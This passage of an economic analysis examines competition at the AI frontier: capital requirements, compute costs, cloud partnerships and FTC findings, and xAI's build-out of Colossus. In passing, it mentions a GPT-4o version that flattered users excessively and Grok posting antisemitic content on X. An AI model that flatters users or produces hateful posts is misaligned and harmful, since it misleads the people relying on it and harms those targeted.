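Loss may also be the wrong measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving the same three researchers, proved that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. On measures without a limit, the gap generally closes only if performance grows very slowly, at a rate below the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

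The same ability can look different on the two kinds of measure. A programmer who checks an AI's work every few hours wants it to be right as often as possible. It can't be right more than 100 per cent of the time, so a cheaper model will eventually be almost as good. But a programmer who wants to hand over the longest job an AI can manage may always prefer the bigger model. Even improving from 98 to 99 per cent means halving the errors, which takes roughly 90 times the compute under the scaling law above.

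For routine work, a model slightly worse than the best is often good enough. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, says that cheaper models can handle many everyday tasks and cost up to 50 times less. Followers therefore limit what leaders can charge for such tasks. Goldstein and Salib concede that a leader may be able to charge monopoly prices for whatever no open-weight model can yet do. They expect this period to be short for any given task, but the hardest tasks at any given time may be worth a lot. Pilz and colleagues suggest that AI systems might compete directly in areas such as trading and law, where even a slightly better system could earn much more.

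### Reinforcement learning and user data

Goldstein and Salib think that the loop between user data and better models was never as powerful as the network effects of social media, and that reinforcement learning has made it less important. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The developer needs good problems, reliable ways to check the answers, and virtual environments for the model to work in, but not millions of ordinary conversations. Goldstein and Salib suggest that too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, citing a version of GPT-4o that flattered people excessively.

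*An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 people from AI laboratories and the start-ups that build these environments. A typical environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which a model has to build a table and the software checks the result. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as the workplace messaging service Slack can cost around $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000. A newcomer can buy environments from many of the same suppliers as OpenAI, but it could not buy ChatGPT's user records.

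This supports Goldstein and Salib's argument, but a rich developer still has advantages. It can pay four or five times the usual price for exclusive use of an environment. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Training on a task also takes about $2,400 worth of compute by one estimate, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. User data still matters, because companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn their users' work into training tasks. Reinforcement learning seems to shrink the data advantage and make it easier to overcome with money.

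### How open a leader chooses to be

Customers could also become attached to a leader for a reason that does not depend on the leader learning from them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a market with an established developer, an entrant that arrives later, and a company that builds a product on one of their models. In the first period, only the established developer's model is available. That developer sets a fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much information and tooling it provides and how freely it lets others modify its model. In the second period, the company can switch to the entrant's model.

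Openness makes the established developer's model easier to adapt, but some of what it publishes also makes the entrant's model easier to adopt. Meanwhile, the customer gains experience with the first model that it would partly lose by switching. The best strategy for the established developer depends on how valuable that experience is:

- If it is worth little, the developer charges a high fee, opens up fully and lets the customer leave. Xu and colleagues call this Harvest.
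- If it is worth more, the developer still charges a high fee but publishes less, to make switching harder. This is Defend.
- If it is worth a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and becomes more open again, though not fully. The customer then uses the model so much that it has a strong reason to stay. This is Dominate.

In the basic model, a rival always enters, so the established developer limits openness to keep its customer rather than to prevent entry. The rival may still fail to win that customer. New developers are therefore weak evidence of an open market unless customers are willing to switch to them.

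Forcing a developer to be open does not always help. If full openness makes it impossible to keep a customer, a developer that would have charged a low fee may raise it to collect what it can before the customer leaves. The customer then invests less in adapting the model at first, and the loss from this can outweigh the later benefit of easier switching. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with other models.

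We cannot learn from the model how valuable that experience is in practice. Many customers appear able to switch. The head of the software company Kong told Axios in July 2026 that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because the leading models were too expensive. But developers do not always keep their models open. Meta, which Azoulay and colleagues had seen as newcomers' best hope, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without letting people download it.

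### Market power and innovation

If followers quickly compete away a leader's profits, companies may have little reason to spend money on leading. Goldstein and Salib answer that a little market power can be useful. A patent rewards an inventor with a temporary monopoly, and a few months with the best model could reward an AI developer in the same way. They credit the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt with showing that innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to push them but can still profit.

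They suggest that AI may already be near this point, with about four companies at the frontier and many others close behind. They therefore oppose utility-style regulation of AI companies' prices and quality. They also doubt that governments would achieve much by funding new entrants, since private investors are already spending enormous sums.

An open market in this sense can have only a few leaders. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but compete so fiercely that they keep only 1 per cent of it as profit. Customers would benefit from low prices, but a newcomer would still have to challenge four companies of that size.

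The argument about innovation depends on leaders earning unusually high profits before followers catch up. Goldstein and Salib assume this for the sake of argument, but they also say that the leading companies are losing money. Investors hoping for future profits are currently paying for much of the innovation. If rising costs later drive out most followers, the leaders could keep prices high for longer, and the case for leaving them alone would be weaker. Goldstein and Salib allow for this possibility by recommending that governments do nothing "at least for now".

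## The view that the frontier is open only to very large capital

If investors are paying for much of today's competition, the number of competitors may mainly reflect how much investors are willing to spend. Proponents of the middle view accept that the frontier has more serious contenders than it had in 2023, but they argue that all of them can draw on sums that only technology giants, governments or the largest investors can supply. On this view, the cost of entry never fell, but more companies could pay it because capital was plentiful.

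### A forecast and its revision

Kevin Zhang, who writes the newsletter East Wind, came to this view after getting a forecast partly wrong. The newsletter directory Reletter describes him on its *East Wind* page as an investor, founder and engineer. In *Capital and Industry* (2025), he argued that the set of contenders was final and that no new source of capital was likely to back another credible challenger.

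Zhang's reasons were mostly financial. In 2021 and 2022, investors could back a serious developer with tens of millions or the low hundreds of millions of dollars. By 2025, Amazon was spending about $100 billion a year on capital projects and Alphabet $85 billion. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence had each raised about $2 billion, which Zhang thought might not be enough. In the first half of that year, 11 companies had received more than a third of American venture funding, at prices only the largest funds could afford. Even the leaders needed new sources of money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long been wary of Middle Eastern investors, but concluded that without them it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

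Zhang expected Chinese start-ups to run short of capital first. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) each needed at least $1 billion in its next round, and he did not think China had enough venture capital for that. He thought newcomers could still win, for example with a design that made the leaders' compute much less valuable or a breakthrough in robotics.

A year later, in *The Warring States Period*, Zhang wrote that the frontier had "reopened, but it has not democratized". His ten large developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) in the United States, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax in China, and Mistral in France. He admitted that he had underestimated how eagerly investors around the world would finance challengers, and how quickly the lead could change. The Chinese developers had raised billions after all, some of them on the stock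 market. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX could pay for repeated attempts with money from their other businesses.

So the forecast's central claim, about the supply of capital, was wrong. The forecast was more accurate about the companies, since all ten already existed in 2025 and *Capital and Industry* mentions every one. No start-up founded since then is on the list, although a year is very little time to raise money, find compute and train a competitive model.

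Investors had drawn up a similar list before. Sequoia Capital's 2025 essay *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* named five "finalists" that emerged in 2024 as other developers gave up: OpenAI with Microsoft, Anthropic with Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI. Within a year, a new group that included DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence was claiming that talent mattered more than compute. But talent had become expensive too, and star researchers could command tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Sequoia noted that each laboratory had a very rich company or individual behind it.

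Zhang offers two reasons why investors keep funding newcomers. One is that a newcomer might be the first to set off the intelligence feedback loop that worries Korinek and Vipra. The other is the liquidation preference, a common contract term under which investors get their money back before the founders and staff receive anything if an established company buys a failing start-up. A fund can therefore back a long shot without expecting to lose its whole stake, as long as a large company would still buy the start-up if it failed.

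### Entry through alliances

A start-up also needs chips and customers. *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, argues that start-ups at the frontier have to get both through alliances with large technology firms. It calls these deals "co-opetition" because the partners both cooperate and compete. The large firm supplies compute and builds the start-up's model into products such as its search engine or office software, but it may also be developing its own model. Start-ups without such a deal can still make smaller models or applications.

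xAI is an exception, since it relied on Elon Musk's fortune and friendly investors instead of a cloud company. That still fits the middle view, because very few founders could do the same.

Bruegel doubts that competition authorities can do much about the cost of training. They can object to exclusive contracts or stop a large firm from favouring its own models, but training would still be expensive. Sharing out the chips would also be difficult, because only one developer can use a chip at a time. If suppliers served customers in order, the first could buy all the chips and resell them, and there is no obvious way to set fair quotas. European competition law can sometimes require the owner of an essential facility to let rivals use it, but Bruegel thinks this does not apply to AI hardware, because developers can get it from more than one source.

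Governments could build supercomputers, but they would face the same problem of deciding who gets to use them. Bruegel also thinks the frontier is beyond public budgets. In 2024, Meta was reportedly assembling 350,000 H100 chips at around $30,000 each, a total of more than $10 billion. If costs kept growing at the same rate, even the largest firms might eventually have to pool their resources. So far, they have mostly spent more instead, and by mid-2026 Zhang put annual capital spending at around $1 trillion.

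### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The best evidence on these alliances is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator. The report covers contracts and internal documents that the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over. According to public reports, Microsoft has invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

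The developers agreed to spend a large part of that money on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic reportedly promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's over five years. One cloud company reasoned that it was taking little risk, because it could resell the equipment or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

The cloud companies also got some influence. At least one had a right to advance notice of important decisions, and more than one had access to its partner's core technology. Amazon and Google held shares in Anthropic without voting rights. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024 and was its exclusive cloud provider. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud.

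In return, the developers got compute at a discount. Some discounts were much larger than those cloud companies advertised, although FTC staff could not compare them with the discounts other big customers had negotiated privately. The staff described cloud companies as "by far the largest" source of both money and compute for the two developers. Switching cloud providers was also slow. OpenAI still seemed to be moving its work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began.

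Other start-ups may have had less compute as a result. In 2023, one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed many chips for a short time but could not sign long contracts. An internal document also included a complaint that a few large customers, on steep discounts, were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips.

The report strongly supports Bruegel's account of how OpenAI and Anthropic obtained compute, but it is weaker evidence that their alliances kept others out. Staff studied only three partnerships and did not assess their overall effect on competition. In a *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported publishing the facts but called the section on possible consequences speculation. The evidence about start-ups not getting enough compute comes from that section and dates from a period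 when chips were severely scarce.

The best-known exclusive arrangement, between Microsoft and OpenAI, ended on April 27, 2026, according to Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026). OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. By October, OpenAI was bringing its models to Google's cloud, the last of the three major American platforms without them, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported.

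Microsoft and OpenAI remain closely tied. Microsoft kept its 27 per cent stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. It also received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, as Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. That is far more than it had invested in OpenAI by late 2024.

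But Microsoft is also becoming more of a rival. It began replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in some features (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). The FTC had earlier found that an unnamed cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough. A start-up that enters through an alliance may therefore be helping its partner become a competitor.

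### Competition among giants

Even if only very large companies can enter, they may compete hard afterwards. Usage data from the coding tool Cursor show a different top model nearly every month in 2025, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Zhang found that Meta was charging less for its Muse Spark model than Chinese developers charged for comparable ones, and he expects such competition to reduce profits. One investor told Axios that open-weight models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries, and the other 5 per cent would perhaps go to OpenAI or Anthropic.

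This is close to what Goldstein and Salib predict, so we cannot use low prices and a changing lead to decide which view is right. Their open market can have only a few leaders, whereas the middle view is about who can become one of them. That view also gives a reason not to take a count of ten competitors at face value. Google, for instance, competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it and sells it compute.

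### When investors lose confidence

The middle view implies that entry will slow when capital becomes scarce, and China has provided an early test. The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) reported in late October that an index of leading Chinese AI and chip companies had fallen 40 per cent in less than four months, wiping out about $480 billion of market value. Z.ai's shares had lost more than 80 per cent in four months, and MiniMax's had at one point been almost 90 per cent below their peak, according to Huxiu's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026).

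A fall like that makes it much harder to keep up. If a company worth $20 billion sells $2 billion of new shares, the buyers own about 9 per cent of it. If its value then falls by 80 per cent to $4 billion, raising another $2 billion means giving up a third of the company. And if the cost of frontier training has meanwhile risen 3.5-fold, in line with Epoch AI's trend, the company needs $7 billion, which is more than it is worth.

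Revenue will not fill the gap soon. Huxiu cites estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group that seven major Chinese developers together had annualised revenue of about $10.7 billion from their models between March and August 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic had over $100 billion. MiniMax had sales of around $120 million in the first half of the year, and the direct costs of providing its products left 17.9 per cent of that, about $21 million, for research and everything else. Huxiu blames a price war and customers with little money to spend, and considers Chinese models already good enough for many business uses.

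It is too early to say that new developers can no longer enter. Models released this autumn depend on money raised earlier, so any effect on entry should take time to appear. Investors also still value Z.ai highly. On October 22, it was worth about 129 times its annual sales, compared with about 76 times for Anthropic at an assumed valuation. A wider slump could even help some newcomers. Zhang warns that slower revenue growth could leave hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing capacity without customers, and its owners would probably rent it out cheaply.

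### Telling the three views apart

The middle view is hard to test unless its proponents say how much capital is "very large". According to Zhang, the price of a serious attempt rose from tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to possibly more than $2 billion in about four years. Without a figure fixed in advance, any newcomer's success or failure can be explained by whether it had enough money.

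DeepSeek raised its $7 billion long after it released R1, so its success seems to have attracted the capital. Similarly, Zhang says that OpenAI and Anthropic's early technical lead brought in users and then made it possible to raise tens of billions. A fair test of whether the frontier is open only to very large capital would look at what a newcomer could spend before it caught up.

| What happens | If compute entrenches the leaders | If the market is open | If only large capital can enter |
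|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer spends tens of billions of dollars | It still falls short | It can reach the frontier | It can reach the frontier |
| A newcomer spends a few hundred million | It falls far behind | It stays close behind the leaders | It falls far behind |
| Investors withdraw | The leaders keep their places | Cheap followers keep arriving | Entry stops, and firms with other profits gain ground |

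The last row could also help distinguish the middle view from the case for entrenchment. Among the leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside investors, while Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from advertising. If access to capital is what matters, a long slump should hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Alphabet and Meta. Huxiu reports that some investors have already cut their expected valuation of Anthropic at its public offering from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. At the lower valuation, Anthropic could still raise far more than any newcomer.

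## What it costs to reach the frontier

Zhang estimated the cost of a serious attempt from what start-ups were raising. Another method is to add up what a newcomer has to buy. Published totals range from tens of millions of dollars to tens of billions, mainly because they include different expenses.

### What the estimates count

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, the most for any publicly announced model at the time, and that the hardware for that run cost $800 million to buy.

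Both figures can be right because the hardware outlasts the run. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value each year as better ones come out, and they charge a training run only for the value lost while it lasts. If GPT-4's hardware was two years old when training began, it would have been worth about $420 million at that point and would have lost another $35 million over a 95-day run. Electricity brings the total cost of the run close to $40 million.

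A developer that rents chips also pays for the owner's profit and the time the chips stand idle. When Cottier and colleagues repeated their estimates with public rental prices, the results were about twice as high on average. They think this overstates what large developers pay, since those companies own their chips or negotiate discounts. A small newcomer is more likely to pay close to the public price.

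These figures exclude experiments and staff. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final training run. For four models, including GPT-4, they estimated that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost. Later evidence suggests that experiments cost more than they assumed. Denain and Wu estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research compute as on final training runs.

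| What the figure counts | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wear on hardware and energy in the final run | GPT-4 | $40 million |
| Purchase of the hardware for that run | GPT-4 | $800 million |
| A year's compute for research and development | OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion |
| A year's compute, including serving users | OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion |
| A year's total costs | OpenAI, 2025 | $34 billion |

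The largest figure is 850 times the smallest, although some of the difference reflects growth between 2023 and 2025. Headlines about the cost of training a model usually refer to the kind of cost in the first row.

### How fast training costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models that were each among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 per cent interval 2.0 to 2.9). Costs calculated from rental prices grew at almost the same rate. They extended the trend from GPT-4 and forecast that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford.

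That date is now a few weeks away, and the forecast looks about right or slightly low. Comparable estimates for newer models are scarce. Goldstein and Salib suggest $1 billion for GPT-5 but don't calculate it in detail. Matsuoka's *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026) puts a frontier training run in 2026 at about $1.5 billion. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, they would reach about $700 million by the middle of 2026. At Epoch AI's more recent rate of 3.5-fold, they would reach about $2.5 billion.

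Some people expected billion-dollar runs much sooner. Cottier and colleagues report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024. OpenAI probably didn't, since Denain and Wu's figures imply that its final runs that year cost about $480 million in total.

Matsuoka expects a frontier run to cost between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030, depending on how long the current shortage of memory chips lasts. Matsuoka assumes the compute in such runs grows 2.5-fold a year, half the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020. If costs instead kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Matsuoka's starting point, a run in 2030 would cost about $50 billion.

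### What a leading developer spends in a year

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to media reports that Epoch AI cites. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Compute is the largest cost but not the only one. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, summarised in Awesome Capital (2026), puts compute at 57 to 70 per cent of the total at each. OpenAI is much larger. Its audited accounts for 2025, which a journalist made public, show total costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

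Anthropic's compute spending started much lower than OpenAI's and has grown faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It has grown about 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI.

Judging by Anthropic's filing for its public share offering, a newcomer probably could not avoid most of this spending by having no customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

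Anthropic's customers pay its bills. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had reached the frontier using only about $10 billion of its investors' money. A newcomer can't assume it would cost its investors so little. Anthropic's revenue grew alongside its compute bill, whereas a company starting in 2026 would face a bill of billions of dollars before it had anything to sell.

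### Building and renting

A developer that wants its own data centre needs most of the money at the start. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The estimate is for an American hyperscaler that fills the building with Nvidia's GB200 servers and takes its power from the grid. One gigawatt is about half the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

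Epoch AI converts the purchase into a yearly cost by spreading it over the life of the equipment and adding the return investors would expect on their money. The result is about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs. That estimate falls to about $7 billion if the chips stay useful for seven years and rises to $13 billion if they last three.

A renter pays roughly this yearly cost plus the owner's profit, a much lower barrier than $38 billion. A newcomer can also rent a fraction of a site. But the owner must recover the $38 billion, so it prefers tenants who commit for years. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of compute commitments by November 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers have made no such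 commitment to it and can leave at any time.

A developer that rents chips therefore doesn't need the capital to buy them, but it must convince others that it will pay the rent. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this. A company set up for the purpose arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, buy more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders. Broadcom, a supplier that profits when more of these chips go into use, has agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt if the payments stop.

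Other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. They will rent these to Fluidstack, a data-centre company that will supply Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Anthropic announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the leaders' compute in the near future.

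The same deals are less encouraging for a newcomer. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on the largest part of the chip loan, $24 billion that Broadcom supports. Lenders without that support wanted 8.5 per cent, partly because they are repaid last. At that rate, the $24 billion would cost an extra $660 million a year. Even these lenders were relying on a tenant with billions of dollars in sales. A start-up with no product would probably have to pay more still, if it could borrow on this scale at all.

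### The rise in rental prices

A company that can't commit for years has to rent for shorter periods, and in 2026 that became expensive. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent since the start of the year, and thought the most likely cause was purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic. A start-up paying the new price got about 23 per cent less compute for the same money. It might reasonably have planned on getting more, since chips had been getting steadily better for their price.

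Supply did not keep up even though the hyperscalers were on course for nearly $700 billion in capital spending that year, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April. Some of that money was for buildings and power contracts that would provide compute only later.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion renting short-term compute capacity, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. Its total compute spending rose from 48 to 58 per cent of revenue in one quarter, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

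Anthropic also rents Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Matsuoka puts the site's power at roughly 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's model implies that owning and running that much capacity would cost about $2.6 billion a year, while Anthropic pays $15 billion. The comparison is rough because the rent also covers part of a second site, but Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

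The leaders can afford such prices more easily than a newcomer can. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold between the start of the year and August. A start-up without sales has to pay the higher prices out of its capital, which leaves it less time to produce a competitive model.

At least one newcomer, Reflection AI, could still rent the same kind of capacity, and signed a lease with SpaceX. The evidence for higher costs is stronger than the evidence that any start-up was shut out.

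### New chips and paid-off chips

In a July 2026 paper, Matsuoka argues that companies that bought chips earlier have a lasting advantage. Matsuoka calculates that a newcomer buying the latest chips in 2026 pays about 3.2 times as much to serve a model as a company running older chips it has already paid off. The figure comes from a scenario analysis based on assumed prices and speeds, not on companies' accounts.

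The calculation concerns inference, in which a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory to produce each token of an answer. Memory speed therefore usually limits how fast the chip works, so Matsuoka measures cost per petabyte (a million gigabytes) read from memory. The main assumptions are that owners pay off their hardware over four years, that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that other operations cost 25 cents per chip per hour.

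An H100 that its owner has paid off costs about 32 cents an hour in electricity and operations. At half its theoretical speed, it reads about 6 petabytes an hour from memory, so each petabyte costs $0.054. Nvidia's newer GB300 reads about 16 petabytes an hour and costs 40 cents an hour to run. But memory was extremely expensive in 2026, and Matsuoka's figures imply that buying the chip and the equipment around it adds $2.36 an hour, which brings the total to $0.174 per petabyte.

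So the whole gap comes from the cost of buying the chip. Without that, the GB300 would cost about $0.025 per petabyte, less than half as much as the old chip. In the scenario, the newcomer's disadvantage narrows to 1.9-fold in 2027, when a better generation of chips arrives. It then widens to about 3-fold if memory prices return to normal in 2028, or more than 4-fold if the shortage lasts until 2030, because by then the established owners have paid off newer chips.

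The scenario probably overstates the advantage. A company that uses its old chips gives up the rent it could charge for them, and in 2026 that rent was high. Counting the lost rent as a cost would remove much of the gap. Very large models also require more old chips than new ones. Matsuoka estimates that one such open-weight model needs about ten H100s but only three GB300s. Even so, an owner of paid-off chips could survive a price war that would ruin a company still paying for new ones.

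Matsuoka uses "incumbent" to mean any company with chips it has largely paid for, whatever its age or the quality of its models. Meta and xAI count as incumbents because they bought large fleets before memory prices rose. OpenAI is in a weaker position because its Stargate data-centre programme bought a great deal of memory at or near peak prices. The advantage therefore protects the owners of data centres, as Azoulay and colleagues' complementary assets do. A leading developer benefits only if it owns chips or can rent them cheaply. The calculation leaves out training, which a newcomer has to pay for first.

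### A challenger's budget in 2023 and 2026

These figures allow a rough estimate of the least a credible challenger would have to spend in a year, assuming it rents its compute, trains one frontier-scale model and has too few users for the cost of serving them to matter much.

For 2023, the challenger's final run is the size of GPT-4's and costs $80 million, twice the $40 million estimate, because the challenger rents its compute. For 2026, the final run costs $1.5 billion, which is Matsuoka's figure. In both years, the challenger spends four times the cost of the final run on all its research compute. That ratio is at the top of Cottier and colleagues' range and a little below MiniMax's. Compute makes up 70 per cent of the challenger's spending, and the rest goes on staff and other costs.

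| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $80 million | $1.5 billion |
| All research compute | $320 million | $6 billion |
| Total budget for the year | About $460 million | About $8.6 billion |
| Largest funding round of the year | $10 billion (OpenAI) | $122 billion (OpenAI) |
| A large round for a young start-up | $1.3 billion (Inflection) | $1 billion (Mirendil) |

The 2023 estimate is reasonable, since Anthropic spent $433 million on compute that year, including some for serving customers. The 2026 estimate may be low, since Anthropic spent more than $4 billion on research compute in the first six months of that year. A challenger that experimented as much as OpenAI did in 2024 would need about two and a half times the budget in either year.

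The largest funding rounds have roughly kept up with the cost of entry. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023 would have paid for a minimal challenger for more than 20 years, and OpenAI's $122 billion round of March 2026 would pay for one for 14. That round was larger than the roughly $100 billion that all the companies in Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* had raised by August 2025. Anthropic raised $65 billion soon afterwards, according to BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation*. The announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean investor, shows that hyperscalers had already promised $15 billion of that.

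Young start-ups' funding has not kept up with the minimum budget. Inflection's $1.3 billion, raised in June 2023 when the company was about a year old, would have covered that budget for nearly three years. Mirendil's $1 billion would cover about six weeks in 2026, and AMI's similar sum would last no longer. Even the $7 billion that DeepSeek raised would last only about ten months at this rate.

If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a start-up content to stay six months behind the leaders needs about a quarter of their compute, which would bring the budget down to a little over $2 billion. That is still twice what Mirendil raised. A billion dollars was enough for a start-up to try to reach the frontier in 2023, but in 2026 a start-up with that much would also need a much richer backer or a way to manage with far less compute.

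## Whether money can buy a place: xAI

xAI has come closer than any other newcomer to spending like a leader. Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI in 2015, set it up in March 2023 with no models, data centres or customers. Less than two years later, it released the largest known model of its time. Its history since then is the best available evidence on whether money can buy a place at the frontier, and whether it can keep one.

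### Building Colossus

xAI at first rented computing power, which Oracle supplied at least through 2024, according to Epoch AI. It released Grok-1 in November 2023. In 2024, it raised about $12 billion in two funding rounds and built its own data centre, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee.

*S-1/A#2* is the main source on how quickly xAI built its computing clusters. It is the June 2026 version of a prospectus that SpaceX, xAI's present owner, first published in May. xAI had its first cluster running in 122 days, inside the shell of an existing factory. The first cluster at a second site, Colossus II, took 91 days. SpaceX compares these times with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data centre on empty land.

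The comparison overstates xAI's speed, because xAI built Colossus in an existing building and the 122 days cover only the first cluster. But xAI still waited only about four months, which weakens the argument that a newcomer must wait a year or two for a data centre while the leaders copy its methods.

Electricity was a harder problem, which xAI partly solved with gas turbines. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that xAI operated nearly 30 of them near Memphis without permits. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that this broke federal law, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued. The company still planned to spend $2.8 billion on turbines over the next three years, and warned investors that a court order or a revoked permit could harm its AI business. Some of xAI's speed therefore came from taking a legal risk.

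The first cluster had about 100,000 H100 chips. Each reportedly cost about $30,000 in 2024, which puts the total at about $3 billion. Every large developer wanted the same chips, so money did not guarantee quick delivery, but Musk was already a major Nvidia customer through his car company, Tesla. In 2024, he had Nvidia send X and xAI thousands of chips that Tesla had reserved, saying that Tesla had nowhere to install them.

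### The largest training runs

A cluster of this size allowed much larger training runs. In the 16-bit format common in training, an H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second, so 100,000 of them could do at most 7.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If xAI achieved a third of that, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-4, the total would be about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. This fits Epoch AI's finding that Grok 3 was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

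xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster of about 200,000 chips and used an unusually large amount of reinforcement learning. The training run took about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4's.

An early version of Grok 3 took first place on the LMSYS leaderboard in February 2025, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Grok 4 first that July. But OpenAI's GPT-5, released about a month after Grok 4, moved ahead of it. xAI launched Grok 4 a day after the company had to remove antisemitic posts that its chatbot had made on X, Musk's social network.

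xAI set the record for training compute with less than half of OpenAI's total compute, by Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. With few users to serve, it could concentrate its chips on one run, so the size of Grok 4 exaggerates how much xAI could spend on experiments and other research.

### What it cost

xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. Because Musk controlled all three companies, SpaceX combined their past results in its accounts, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The AI segment had an operating loss of $1.56 billion in 2024 and $6.36 billion in 2025. Its capital spending was $12.7 billion in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

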